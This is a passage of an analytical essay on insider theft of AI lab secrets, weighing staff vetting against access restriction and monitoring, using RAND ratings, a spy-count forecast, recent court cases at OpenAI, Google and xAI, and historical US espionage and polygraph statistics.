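Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study and co-wrote the 2026 one, told AI Frontiers that strict level 5 measures would apply only to small groups, because most work in a lab doesn't require direct access to the full weights. This argument is persuasive for weights but much less so for insights, which researchers use all day. According to the 2026 study, the conflict between security and productivity is likely to be sharper for insights. It would also be hard to persuade staff to accept isolation. One policy researcher told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would work for a start-up instead.

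### What the ratings can't settle

A feasibility rating measures whether an attack could work, but we also need to know how often it happens. RAND explained in 2024 that its scores roughly represent the chance that a single operation succeeds, and that many attempts would raise the overall risk. If bribery and former employees both score 5, but an intelligence service tries one bribe a year while 200 people leave the lab, the two routes will cause very different losses. The experts in 2024 disagreed even more about frequency than about feasibility.

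The scores also assume that the target is an average technology company with only basic security, so a high score doesn't mean that a lab with good defences is equally exposed. Each score reflects the most capable actor in its category, and an attack counts as a success if it gets the thief one step closer, even if nothing is stolen. The scores convert yes-or-no answers into a five-point scale, so a high score may only mean that nearly everyone thought the attack possible. The 2026 study used an adapted version of the same method.

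The choice of experts probably affected the answers too. Specialists with an intelligence background mostly considered soundproofing and shielded rooms essential against foreign states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Professional background may also have shaped views on human intelligence operations, on which RAND found widely varying opinions in 2024. A panel with ten AI researchers and one security engineer might have said more about staff changing jobs and about how soon a competitor would have had the same idea.

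Independent rediscovery isn't among the study's 44 attack vectors because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an attack vector as a way of acquiring insights without authorisation. They mention rediscovery only as something that shortens an insight's useful life, and leave it to each lab to estimate. Because the list omits what may be the largest route, nobody can use it to calculate the insiders' share of all losses.

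However, public cases are a poor guide to what foreign intelligence services do. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. People who have seen classified files may be right to fear planted staff more than the public record justifies, though outsiders can't check whether they are.

### A forecast with numbers in it

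We have to turn to forecasts for numbers. *Security Forecast* (Dean, April 2025) estimated how many people at the leading US lab would be working for China. It supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it as an example of the quantitative approach they chose not to take.

Dean starts with about 1,000 employees who have broad access to recent algorithmic secrets, and expects about 2,000 through 2026. He assumes that 0.5% of them are compromised at first, actively leaking to the other side as spies or under coercion, rising to a peak of 1% in 2026. That makes about five people at the start and 20 at the peak. The 0.5% is a rough historical rate from a single wartime programme, the Manhattan Project, and it leaves out employees who steal for themselves.

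He considers secrets much harder to protect than weights. A thief would have to take about 1 kilobyte a month of the most valuable information, compared with 2 terabytes for the weights. He describes this as a difference of around a million times, though by his figures it is about two billion. He thought a fairly amateur attempt might well succeed in 2025, for instance with a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner, whom a lab would miss if it vetted only its researchers.

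His figures make it possible to compare vetting with restricting access. Suppose 1% of staff are compromised, each independently of the others, and vetting would halve that rate:

| People with access | Expected number compromised | Chance of at least one | The same chance with vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 2 | 87% | 63% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 39% | 22% |

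If 2,000 people have access, vetting that catches half of the spies leaves ten in place, and one is enough to steal a secret that fits in a kilobyte. If only 50 people have access, the same vetting prevents a good part of the risk. This supports the old argument for closely vetting a few dozen people, and is a reason not to spend heavily on checks for everyone while thousands can still read everything. The calculation probably understates the risk with small groups, because an adversary would try harder to recruit each remaining person. Dean expects the lab to cut access to about 200 people in 2027, and expects China to still have one spy in place until August of that year.

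Dean predicted that US labs probably wouldn't tighten office and staff security enough through 2026 to stop an attacker with $1 million. Anthropic and OpenAI have both more than doubled their recruitment for insider-threat jobs this year. But if the charges over the recorder in OpenAI's conference room are correct, one employee with a cheap device could still get past the defences. After a year, FutureSearch, a group of forecasters who had expected slower progress, found that many of the wider scenario's predictions were close to reality, though this doesn't show whether the figures on spies are accurate.

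Outsiders can't check the figure of 20 compromised employees. The predictions for 2027 aren't due yet, including the one that China will steal the leading lab's weights early in the year. Dean doesn't expect secrets to be able to withstand a top-priority state operation until 2028, and expects that protection to depend mostly on surveillance and security decisions by superhuman AI.

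## Cases of staff accused of taking AI secrets

Court cases offer firmer facts than expert ratings or forecasts, but there are very few. The important questions in each are whether a check before hiring would have found anything, whether later monitoring could have, and whether the know-how reached anyone else. Only one of the people discussed here has been through a criminal trial, so much of what follows is allegation.

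### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 an OpenAI team that searches for listening devices swept an executive conference room in San Francisco. It found a recorder plugged into the back of the television and covered with toilet paper, according to Forlini's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (2026). On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer accused of planting it. OpenAI, where he had worked since July 2025, fired him the same day.

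The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint, which says that someone installed the device on about 28 September and encrypted its contents. Alfozan was not authorised to enter the room, and cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed him near it. The FBI also says that in late September he used his wife's account to ask a chatbot about building and installing audio recorders and encrypting recordings. He allegedly asked a workplace tool where executives held their meetings. After the device was found, OpenAI put a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October. ABC News reports that he allegedly left a bag containing his wallet, his identification and a second recorder in another room.

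Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one count of using a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The complaint does not state a purpose for the recordings or identify a recipient. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial should begin on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

Officials' public statements have gone well beyond the charge. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the arrest to "winning the global super intelligence race". Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk, then released him in November on a $1 million bond. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

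The government's suspicions rest mainly on his Saudi connections. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes a memo in which prosecutors argued for keeping him in custody. They say that throughout 2025 and 2026 he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. He replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, when his parental leave was due to start.

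Prosecutors also say that a Saudi military official booked a flight out of the country for Alfozan's wife and son after his arrest. Alfozan's lawyer replied that the official is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Alfozan is a venture partner in a Saudi venture capital firm, according to a CNBC report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

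An ordinary background check in July 2025 would probably have found very little. Alfozan had spent five years at Meta and held degrees from MIT and Berkeley. If he already had the venture capital role, a search for outside business interests might have found it, but many engineers in San Francisco invest on the side. The WhatsApp messages may well have begun before OpenAI hired him, but an employer has no right to read them. Requiring a government clearance would have excluded him as a foreign national, whatever his conduct.

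There were more signs for monitoring to detect. Besides asking about meeting rooms, he allegedly used an internal AI tool to look for documents on executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out who would probably meet Saudi ministers. An alert on such questions from an engineer with no part in those meetings might have exposed him before the sweep did. OpenAI could not see the chatbot questions on his wife's account.

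The sweep found the device within about two days, but prosecutors later said that his personal computer held dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI from throughout September. If so, he had been recording for weeks before anyone noticed. Forlini treats his return to the room on 5 October as a further security failure, because OpenAI says it had restricted his access to parts of the office by the time of his arrest. OpenAI may have let him return partly on purpose, since it was coordinating with the FBI and had just put a camera in the room.

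The statements cited here from OpenAI and prosecutors do not establish whether anything reached an outsider. OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" of the employee improperly accessing or removing model weights, source code or customer data. That statement does not cover conversations, which a hidden recorder would capture. Prosecutors say many of the recordings include discussion of possible trade secrets. They also accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

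No public evidence shows that anyone else received any of this. His lawyer says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, and prosecutors reply that the investigation isn't over. Even if everything in the prosecutors' memo is true, he might have been more an engineer preparing for his next job than a spy with a handler. OpenAI's loss could be the same either way, but a check designed to find spies would be less likely to catch an engineer preparing for his next job.

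### Linwei Ding and Google's computing systems

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to 10.

Google hired Ding in 2019. According to the indictment, he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He copied material into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. This design know-how is bulky, more like a training pipeline than the Chinchilla rule.

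A few weeks after the first uploads, a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer. He later founded a second company in China and ran it while still employed by Google. A background check in 2019 couldn't have found either role, because neither existed yet. A yearly check on outside jobs might have found them well before Google did and limited the damage. It wouldn't have prevented the first uploads, which by the prosecution's dates came before the job offer.

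Google's monitoring missed the uploads for more than a year. In December 2023 the company noticed Ding uploading more files, this time from China, and questioned him. He said he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google learned only later that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing. It then found that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at a Google office in the United States while he was in China. Comparing his badge records with his travel or logins could have exposed that much earlier.

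The defence argued that the documents weren't trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury disagreed, but vetting can do little when so many people have access.

To convict Ding of economic espionage, prosecutors had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled, but not that anyone in China had built a working system from the files. His company told investors that it could replicate and improve on Google's platform, but a founder seeking investment has an incentive to say so whether or not it is true. The verdict therefore establishes the theft and its intended beneficiary, but not how much lead time Google lost.

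### xAI and a move to OpenAI

xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, in August 2025. It claims that he copied confidential files about its Grok models to a personal device in July, around the time he sold about $7 million of company stock and accepted a job at OpenAI. He resigned a few days later. xAI says it found the copying when it reviewed its security logs in August, and that Li then admitted taking files and trying to hide it.

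These are the plaintiff's claims. In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order protects the plaintiff while the court considers the case, and is not a ruling on whether the claims are true.

Li had joined xAI in early 2024, about 17 months before the alleged copying. Nothing in xAI's account suggests that a background check then would have raised a concern, and the case involves no foreign state. An alert on large transfers by employees who had just sold their stock would have been more likely to raise a concern. The logs evidently contained the information needed for such an alert, but xAI read them only after he had left.

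xAI sued OpenAI separately, and Judge Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI hadn't alleged facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged the thefts or that former xAI staff had used stolen secrets at OpenAI. xAI has said that the files could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of work. However, plaintiffs have an incentive to give high estimates, and a rival with its own frontier models would probably gain much less than a newcomer.

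### Dismissals with no spy in them

Labs also punish staff whom nobody suspects of working for a rival. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026 over alleged mishandling of confidential information. Abdullahi's *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (2026) connects the dismissals to questions about oversight and independent testing of AI. The accusation comes from OpenAI, and the dismissals show only that the company believed it or considered it sufficient grounds to fire them.

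In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its safety team, for allegedly leaking information. He gave a different account in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said he had written a brainstorming document on safety and security, removed what he considered sensitive and sent it to three outside researchers for comment. When he asked what was confidential in it, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

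Aschenbrenner had also sent OpenAI's board a memo arguing that the company's protection against foreign spies was inadequate, and he believed the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied dismissing him over the concerns he raised. He later became one of the best-known advocates of strict vetting for AI researchers.

On his account, vetting wouldn't have prevented the disclosure, since there was no disloyalty to find. A rule requiring someone to review documents before they leave the company would have prevented it, but would also have given managers a veto over what safety researchers tell outsiders. That is a real drawback at a company whose safety claims outsiders want to test.

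### The cases compared

| Case | Motive | From hiring to first known act | Warning signs | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan, OpenAI (awaiting trial) | None given in the complaint; prosecutors point to Saudi recruitment attempts | About 14 months, if the September recordings are his | Foreign contacts, an outside role, questions about executives' meetings | A sweep for listening devices |
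| Ding, Google (convicted by a jury) | His own company in China and, as the jury found, benefit to the Chinese state | About 3 years | Large uploads, outside jobs, long absences | An upload from China |
| Li, xAI (civil claim) | A job at OpenAI, according to xAI | About 17 months | A stock sale and an imminent move | A review of logs after he resigned |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI (dismissed) | Comments on a safety document, by his account | Probably under a year | None of disloyalty | An internal inquiry |

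In the first three cases, the alleged or proven act came more than a year after hiring, and nobody has publicly described anything in the person's past that an ordinary employer would have considered disqualifying. The better opportunities to detect a problem came later, from outside jobs, odd searches and large transfers. Three cases are too few to give a detection rate, but they suggest that a lab that can't fully fund both should spend more on rechecking and monitoring staff than on investigating applicants more deeply.

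A supporter of strict vetting can reply that these are the cases where screening failed or never happened. If a lab turned away a planted applicant last year, there would be no lawsuit and probably no news story. Anthropic has reported applicants with false identities, and some of them presumably failed because somebody checked.

### What the labs have changed

AI companies have begun hiring people who used to catch spies for the government. Anthropic's counterintelligence hiring rose rapidly from nine people in 2024, according to Ma's *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (2026), and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, said that demand for such people exceeds supply.

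These figures are for people hired and don't measure how many thefts were prevented. They also include work other than staff vetting. Anthropic, for example, has advertised for a threat-intelligence engineer, who would presumably spend much of their time on outside attackers.

The companies have rearranged their offices too. Constantin, citing a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" and separated its public meeting rooms from its private ones. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

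Former employees of OpenAI say the company was slow to act on weak security. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had warned leaders about the problem since before ChatGPT came out in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). They said OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. Much of the company's research documentation was also on GitHub and Slack.

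OpenAI disputes part of this. It says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain all its code or the critical details of its models. It also says its recent actions show that the security programme is working. In August 2026, before anyone found the recorder, an executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improving security, one of the sources said.

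The accounts come mostly from unnamed people, some of whom may have left on bad terms, but they fit what Ding's lawyers said about Google's documents. Wide access is convenient for researchers, and managers in a race have little reason to give it up. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If that's right, vetting may appeal to a lab partly because it only delays when someone starts work, whereas compartments slow researchers down every day.

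Staff vetting is unlikely to screen out a company's founder, even though foreign intelligence services may target founders too. Companies can also teach executives to recognise manipulation and give other people a way to step in when the boss won't listen.

### The losses that never become cases

Prosecutors can charge people only for thefts that someone notices, so we can't infer from the number of public cases what share of the losses insiders cause. Suppose AI labs lose 100 insights in a year. There would be three public cases if insiders stole 10 of them and 30% of those thefts became public, but also if insiders stole 60 and 5% of those thefts became public.

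Companies also sometimes keep quiet about thefts they do notice. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal message system in early 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of its technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The theft stayed out of the public record for over a year, until someone talked to a reporter.

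The people who get caught are probably not typical of those who take secrets, either. Ding pitched his company at an investor event, and Alfozan allegedly left a recorder in the same bag as his identification. A trained agent would probably do neither, so the public record may understate the number of planted agents. This is a reason to worry more about spies, but a weaker reason for vetting, because an agent careful enough to avoid the sweeps and logs has probably also prepared for the background check.

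Ordinary diffusion of ideas doesn't lead to court cases. If an engineer had moved from xAI to OpenAI with only what they remembered, there would have been no copied files in the logs and probably no lawsuit. Courts also don't hear about a researcher who says too much at dinner or a rival team that has the same idea a month later. Someone who relied only on court records would conclude that insiders and hackers cause nearly all the loss, because theft is illegal and the other routes mostly aren't.

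A lab could learn more about its undetected thefts by thoroughly checking the logs of randomly chosen departing employees. If it audited 100 leavers and found that four had copied files, it would have a rough rate to compare with the number it had caught by other means. The audit would miss anything people had photographed or memorised, and it would not measure how much loyal staff had given away in conversation.

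## Records of past spies and the accuracy of screening

Unlike the AI industry, the US government has decades of spy cases to study. The Defense Department set up PERSEREC, a research centre on personnel security, in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold codes to the Soviet Union for years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) used the centre's database to describe 209 Americans who began spying, or tried to, between 1947 and 2015.

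### 209 American spies

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Held a clearance at the start | 75% | 68% | 55% |
| Held no clearance | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Joined after someone recruited them | 49% | 36% | 41% |
| Succeeded in passing information | 91% | 61% | 72% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

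About two-thirds of the 209 held a security clearance when they started spying, so the government had vetted them and judged them an acceptable risk. The cases of 186 of them involved traditional spying, in which someone gives government secrets to a foreign state. Of those 186, 72% had their own clearance, and another 16% relied on a former clearance or an accomplice's access.

The share of spies without a clearance has more than doubled. Herbig attributes this partly to prosecutors treating a wider variety of offences as espionage. The recent group includes people who broke export rules or informed on immigrant communities, which doesn't require a clearance. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily show that spies now find it harder to get cleared.

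Volunteers outnumbered recruits by 120 to 87. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 87, and friends or relatives recruited the rest. So in nearly three-quarters of cases, no foreign service had recruited the spy. This makes background checks less effective, because a future volunteer may have no handler or suspicious contacts for an investigator to find.

Herbig calls the fall in long spying careers heartening, but some of it may reflect how long such cases take to come out. Marta Velazquez began working for Cuba in 1983, and US authorities did not make her case public until 2013. Someone who started in 2005 could still be spying without appearing in the figures.

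### People change after the check

*Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) reports that very few people apply for a clearance intending to spy. The best figure comes from a later PERSEREC study, *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), which examined 83 people who had taken material from the Defense Department without permission, all arrested after November 1985. For 74 of them, the researchers found no evidence that they had chosen their job or career in order to steal.

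An employee can turn to spying within a couple of years of joining or after most of a career. Ariel Weinmann joined the Navy in 2003 and deserted with classified files in July 2005, after he had come to resent life on a submarine and his fiancée had left him. Harold Nicholson had been a CIA officer since the 1980s when he began selling secrets to Russia in 1994, and he blamed an expensive divorce. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer working as a contractor, was 59 when he met the Chinese graduate student for whom he took classified documents home. In Herbig's most recent group, just over half were 40 or older when they started spying.

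A check at hiring can't detect later events, such as a divorce, that may contribute to a decision to steal or spy. Jaros and colleagues found that 20 of the 83 people they studied had suffered a setback at work, such as a demotion, that contributed to their decision to steal. Herbig and Wiskoff found a personal crisis in the months before the spying in 27% of 150 cases, but they note that most people have ups and downs in any eight months.

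Some spies did have histories that should have worried someone. Walker had convictions for burglary when he joined the Navy. Roderick Ramsay, who helped sell NATO's plans for defending Europe, robbed a bank the same year he enlisted. Of the 150 spies Herbig and Wiskoff studied, 80% had shown at least one sign that the clearance guidelines treat as a concern, such as debts, heavy drinking or drug use. But this figure doesn't show how well screening for those signs would work, because the researchers already knew who the spies were and couldn't say how many loyal people with clearances had the same problems.

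Money was the most common motive among the 83, but Jaros and colleagues found little evidence of financial pressure and concluded that the cause was mostly greed. This limits how much a credit check can help, because it can find debts but may miss a greedy employee with excellent credit.

None of this gives a detection rate, because the studies leave out people whom screening rejected. Only nine of the 83 had sought or kept a job in order to steal. If screening had rejected another nine like them, it would have stopped half of the people who arrived with bad intentions, but only 9 of 92 disloyal insiders overall, or about 10%. Rejecting people with histories like Walker's would raise that share somewhat, but it would still be far below the 50% assumed in the worked cases on lead time.

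### Ana Montes

Ana Montes was one of the few spies who were already working for a foreign service before they got the job from which they spied. In 1984 she was studying part-time at a Johns Hopkins graduate school in Washington, where she became friends with Velazquez, who recruited her for Cuban intelligence. In March 1985 the two women flew to Madrid, where Cuban agents gave them false passports for the trip to Prague. Other agents there gave them two more passports for the flight to Cuba. In Cuba they learned to use coded radio messages and took practice polygraph tests to make a real one less likely to expose them.

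Montes later became the top official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency. When the FBI arrested her in September 2001, she had been reporting to the Cubans for 17 years. Her name, studies and career were all real. The most damaging fact in her past was the trip, which the false passports hid and which she was very unlikely to list on a questionnaire.

Cuba did something similar with Kendall Myers, who taught at the same school. A Cuban official recruited him and his wife and told him to look for a job in Washington with access to secrets. He became a State Department analyst in 1985, got a Secret and later a Top Secret clearance, and the couple spied for 30 years. An intelligence service interested in AI could just as easily befriend doctoral students years before any lab vets them.

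Later checks missed spies as well. Herbig and Wiskoff count at least six people who got or kept a clearance while they were spying. James Clark had belonged to a spy ring for ten years when he applied for a clearance in 1986, and he lied about two decades in radical and Communist groups. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations while spending lavishly and telling conflicting stories about where the money came from. Herbig and Wiskoff conclude that clearance procedures "are not designed to identify spies". The procedures are for assessing whether someone is reliable, and catching spies is a job for counterintelligence.

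A check can still stop a spy by accident. David Boone, an Army codebreaker, had been working for the Soviets for about two years when investigators noticed his debts in 1990 and took away his access. Nobody suspected him of espionage until much later, but he could no longer get new documents.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Spies are so rare that most people flagged by even a good test are loyal. According to Taylor and Snow (2010), fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason. By Herbig and Wiskoff's figures, 35 known spies were active in 1985, the peak year, when 4.3 million people held Defense Department clearances, or about one known spy for every 120,000 clearance holders. Undiscovered spies would raise the rate, but they would have to outnumber the known ones many times over to make spies common.

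The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example of screening 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, with a test that scores 0.90 for accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. The Council thought this was more accurate than a real polygraph could be. The examiner can set the test either to catch most spies or to accuse few loyal employees.

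At an AI lab with 2,000 researchers, two of them disloyal, the same error rates would lead the sensitive setting to wrongly flag about 320 loyal researchers (16%), with a 20% chance of missing each disloyal one. The strict setting would wrongly flag only about 8 (0.4%), but the chance of missing each disloyal researcher would rise to 80%.

| | 10,000 employees, sensitive | 10,000 employees, strict | Lab of 2,000, sensitive | Lab of 2,000, strict |
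|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disloyal people | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Caught | 8 | 2 | 1.6 on average | 0.4 on average |
| Loyal people flagged | 1,598 | 39 | 320 | 8 |
| Share of those flagged who are disloyal | 0.5% | 4.9% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the strict setting, the test misses eight of the ten spies, but a vendor could still truthfully advertise that it classifies more than 99.5% of the 10,000 employees correctly.

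The sensitive setting would put about one in six of the lab's loyal researchers under suspicion and, assuming the results are independent, would still leave a 36% chance that at least one of the two disloyal people passed. A test that caught the same share of disloyal people would have to flag fewer than one loyal person in 1,000, a rate about 200 times lower, for half of the people it flagged to be disloyal.

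Doctors deal with this problem by following a cheap test with a more accurate one. Suppose the lab investigated everyone who failed, and the investigations cleared 95% of the loyal people and correctly identified three-quarters of the disloyal ones. That would leave 16 loyal researchers and 1.2 disloyal ones under suspicion, which is much more manageable. But at two weeks each, the investigations would take one investigator about 13 years. The National Research Council noted that no such follow-up test existed for the polygraph, and found no serious research on combining the polygraph with other methods.

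Screening a smaller group helps more. If both disloyal researchers belonged to a team of 50 with access to the lab's best secrets, the sensitive test would flag about eight loyal people. Roughly one in six of all the people flagged would be disloyal, instead of one in 200.

A background investigation covers different questions from a polygraph and will have different error rates, but it has the same base-rate problem. Foreign ties illustrate this. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 17% of the spies were naturalised citizens, more than four times the share in the US population. Foreign services had also recruited two-fifths of the spies with relatives, business or close relationships abroad, but only 6% of the others. These differences justify asking about foreign ties, but don't make them a good test for a lab, where most of the leading researchers may have such ties and very few are spies.

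Counts of refused and revoked clearances wouldn't show how well screening works either, because adjudicators turn people down for debts, drug use and false statements, and nobody can tell which of those people would have spied.

### Checking people while they work

Herbig and Wiskoff argued in 2002 that the government spent too much on checking new applicants and too little on people it already trusted. At the time, people with Top Secret clearances faced a reinvestigation every five years, and people with lower clearances faced one less often. The Defense Department was developing a computer system to check criminal, credit and travel records between reinvestigations.

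The government now does this routinely and calls it continuous vetting. A computer system scans records from government and commercial databases for signs of possible trouble, according to the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. When it finds one, it alerts officials, who decide what to do. The Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders by October 2021. The old reinvestigations ended in June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the government's *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)* (2026). The DCSA (2026), the agency that runs the checks, announced in May that contractors' staff must still fill in an updated questionnaire every five years.

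Continuous vetting does bring problems to light much sooner. The Defense Department reported in January 2025 that possible adverse information now emerges about three years earlier for people with Top Secret clearances and seven years earlier for those with Secret ones, according to *Continuous Vetting vs. Continuous Evaluation*, an article on a jobs site for cleared workers. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* describes a case in which an alert revealed an arrest warrant for attempted murder the day after the incident, five and a half years before the person's next reinvestigation was due.

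These figures measure how quickly officials learn about arrests, debts and the like, not how quickly they find spies. The system produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, from the same jobs site. At that rate, a lab with 2,000 researchers would have to deal with about 90 alerts a year, nearly all of them about people who weren't stealing anything. According to ExecutiveGov, an industry representative complained that unresolved alerts had kept some contractors' employees from moving to new posts.

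Continuous vetting would probably have done little in the AI cases. Alfozan's alleged contacts were in private messages, and selling $7 million of stock before changing jobs, as Li allegedly did, isn't a crime or a debt. Record checks are better at finding employees in serious personal or financial trouble than employees who are doing well in their careers.

Colleagues often know more about a person than databases record. In 32 of the 83 cases that Jaros and colleagues studied, someone noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those someone reported it. A quarter of the 83 had talked about what they were doing with someone other than an accomplice or handler. A lab can train people to report such things without vetting anybody, but this too would produce false alarms, and researchers who fear being reported may talk less openly about their work.

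### Does screening scare spies off?

PERSEREC's database does not include people who decided not to apply because of a background check. Supporters of screening argue that much of its value comes from deterring such people, and that judging it by the spies it missed is unfair. The National Research Council partly agreed. It strongly criticized polygraphs as a way of detecting spies, but thought they probably had some use in deterring violations, drawing out admissions and discouraging unsuitable applicants. It based this on field reports and indirect scientific evidence, so the size of the effect is unknown.

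This kind of deterrence depends on people believing that the test works, whether or not it does. It is fragile because applicants can read about the error rates. The Council also warned that managers who believe in the test may relax other safeguards.

Screening can also lead people to spy. In 1984 Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer with access to secrets about stealth aircraft, was heavily in debt and had a reinvestigation coming up. He feared losing his clearance and then his job, so he tried to sell documents to the Soviets. Edward Lee Howard lost his job at the CIA after he failed a polygraph test, and he spied in revenge. These cases are a reason to treat people decently when they fail a check, though two cases don't show that screening creates more spies than it deters.

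Supporters also say that vetting gives investigators a baseline of someone's normal finances, travel and contacts. Nicholson's case is some evidence for this. He failed a routine polygraph test in October 1995, 16 months after he began spying, which led to surveillance and a closer look at his travel and finances. He was in custody by November 1996. But when investigators rechecked Clyde Conrad, an Army sergeant, three years after he began spying in 1975, they didn't question his unexplained wealth. A baseline is useful only if investigators compare it with later behavior, and we can't tell from a few cases how often they do.

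Known spies may be rare because vetting works. Without it, there might be ten times as many. To find out, we would need to compare vetted staff with similar people who had access to similar secrets but were never vetted, and governments don't run that experiment.

### Who is missing from the records

Like the AI court cases, these studies cover only people the authorities found out about, so they probably undercount careful spies. PERSEREC also counts only American citizens, and Herbig's figures start in 1947. These limits exclude the wartime atomic spies Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, and would exclude Alfozan even if a jury convicted him.

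Most of the people in the database worked in or around government, and Jaros and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to private companies. Commercial thieves seem to have different motives. In a presentation, PERSEREC's director reported that 62% of malicious insiders wanted a second income from their employer's data, and 29% took information when they left for future financial gain (Lang, 2018). Lang's description doesn't include any foreign loyalty that an investigator could look for.

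Stealing is also easier for AI lab employees than for government employees. A government employee who wants to sell secrets usually has to approach a foreign embassy, which the FBI may be watching. An engineer with a job offer from a competitor already has somewhere to use the files, and may half believe they are his own work. The rate of theft in AI labs may therefore be much higher than one in 100,000.

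Someone flagged by screening is more likely to be disloyal if disloyalty is more common. Suppose that 1% of the lab's 2,000 researchers were disloyal, which is the peak rate in Dean's forecast. The sensitive test would catch 16 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 317 others, so about one in 21 of the people flagged would be disloyal, instead of one in 200. This assumes the test detects commercial thieves as well as it detects spies.

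## How know-how spreads between firms in other industries

Spy records and court files cover only deliberate theft, but economists studying manufacturers have also looked at other ways know-how spreads. Since the 1980s they have asked research managers how, and how soon, competitors learn about new technology, and have tracked engineers as they change employers.

### A year to leak, longer to copy

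The economist Edwin Mansfield was the first to measure systematically how fast technology leaks. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (Mansfield, 1985) used data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information on how it worked within about a year.

That year covers every route, including any theft. In the model above, it is the lead time with disloyal insiders still in place. Removing them all would lengthen it from 12 months to 13.3 if they caused a tenth of the total risk, or to 16 if they caused a quarter. Mansfield's averages don't separate theft from other routes, so we can't tell from them which estimate is closer.

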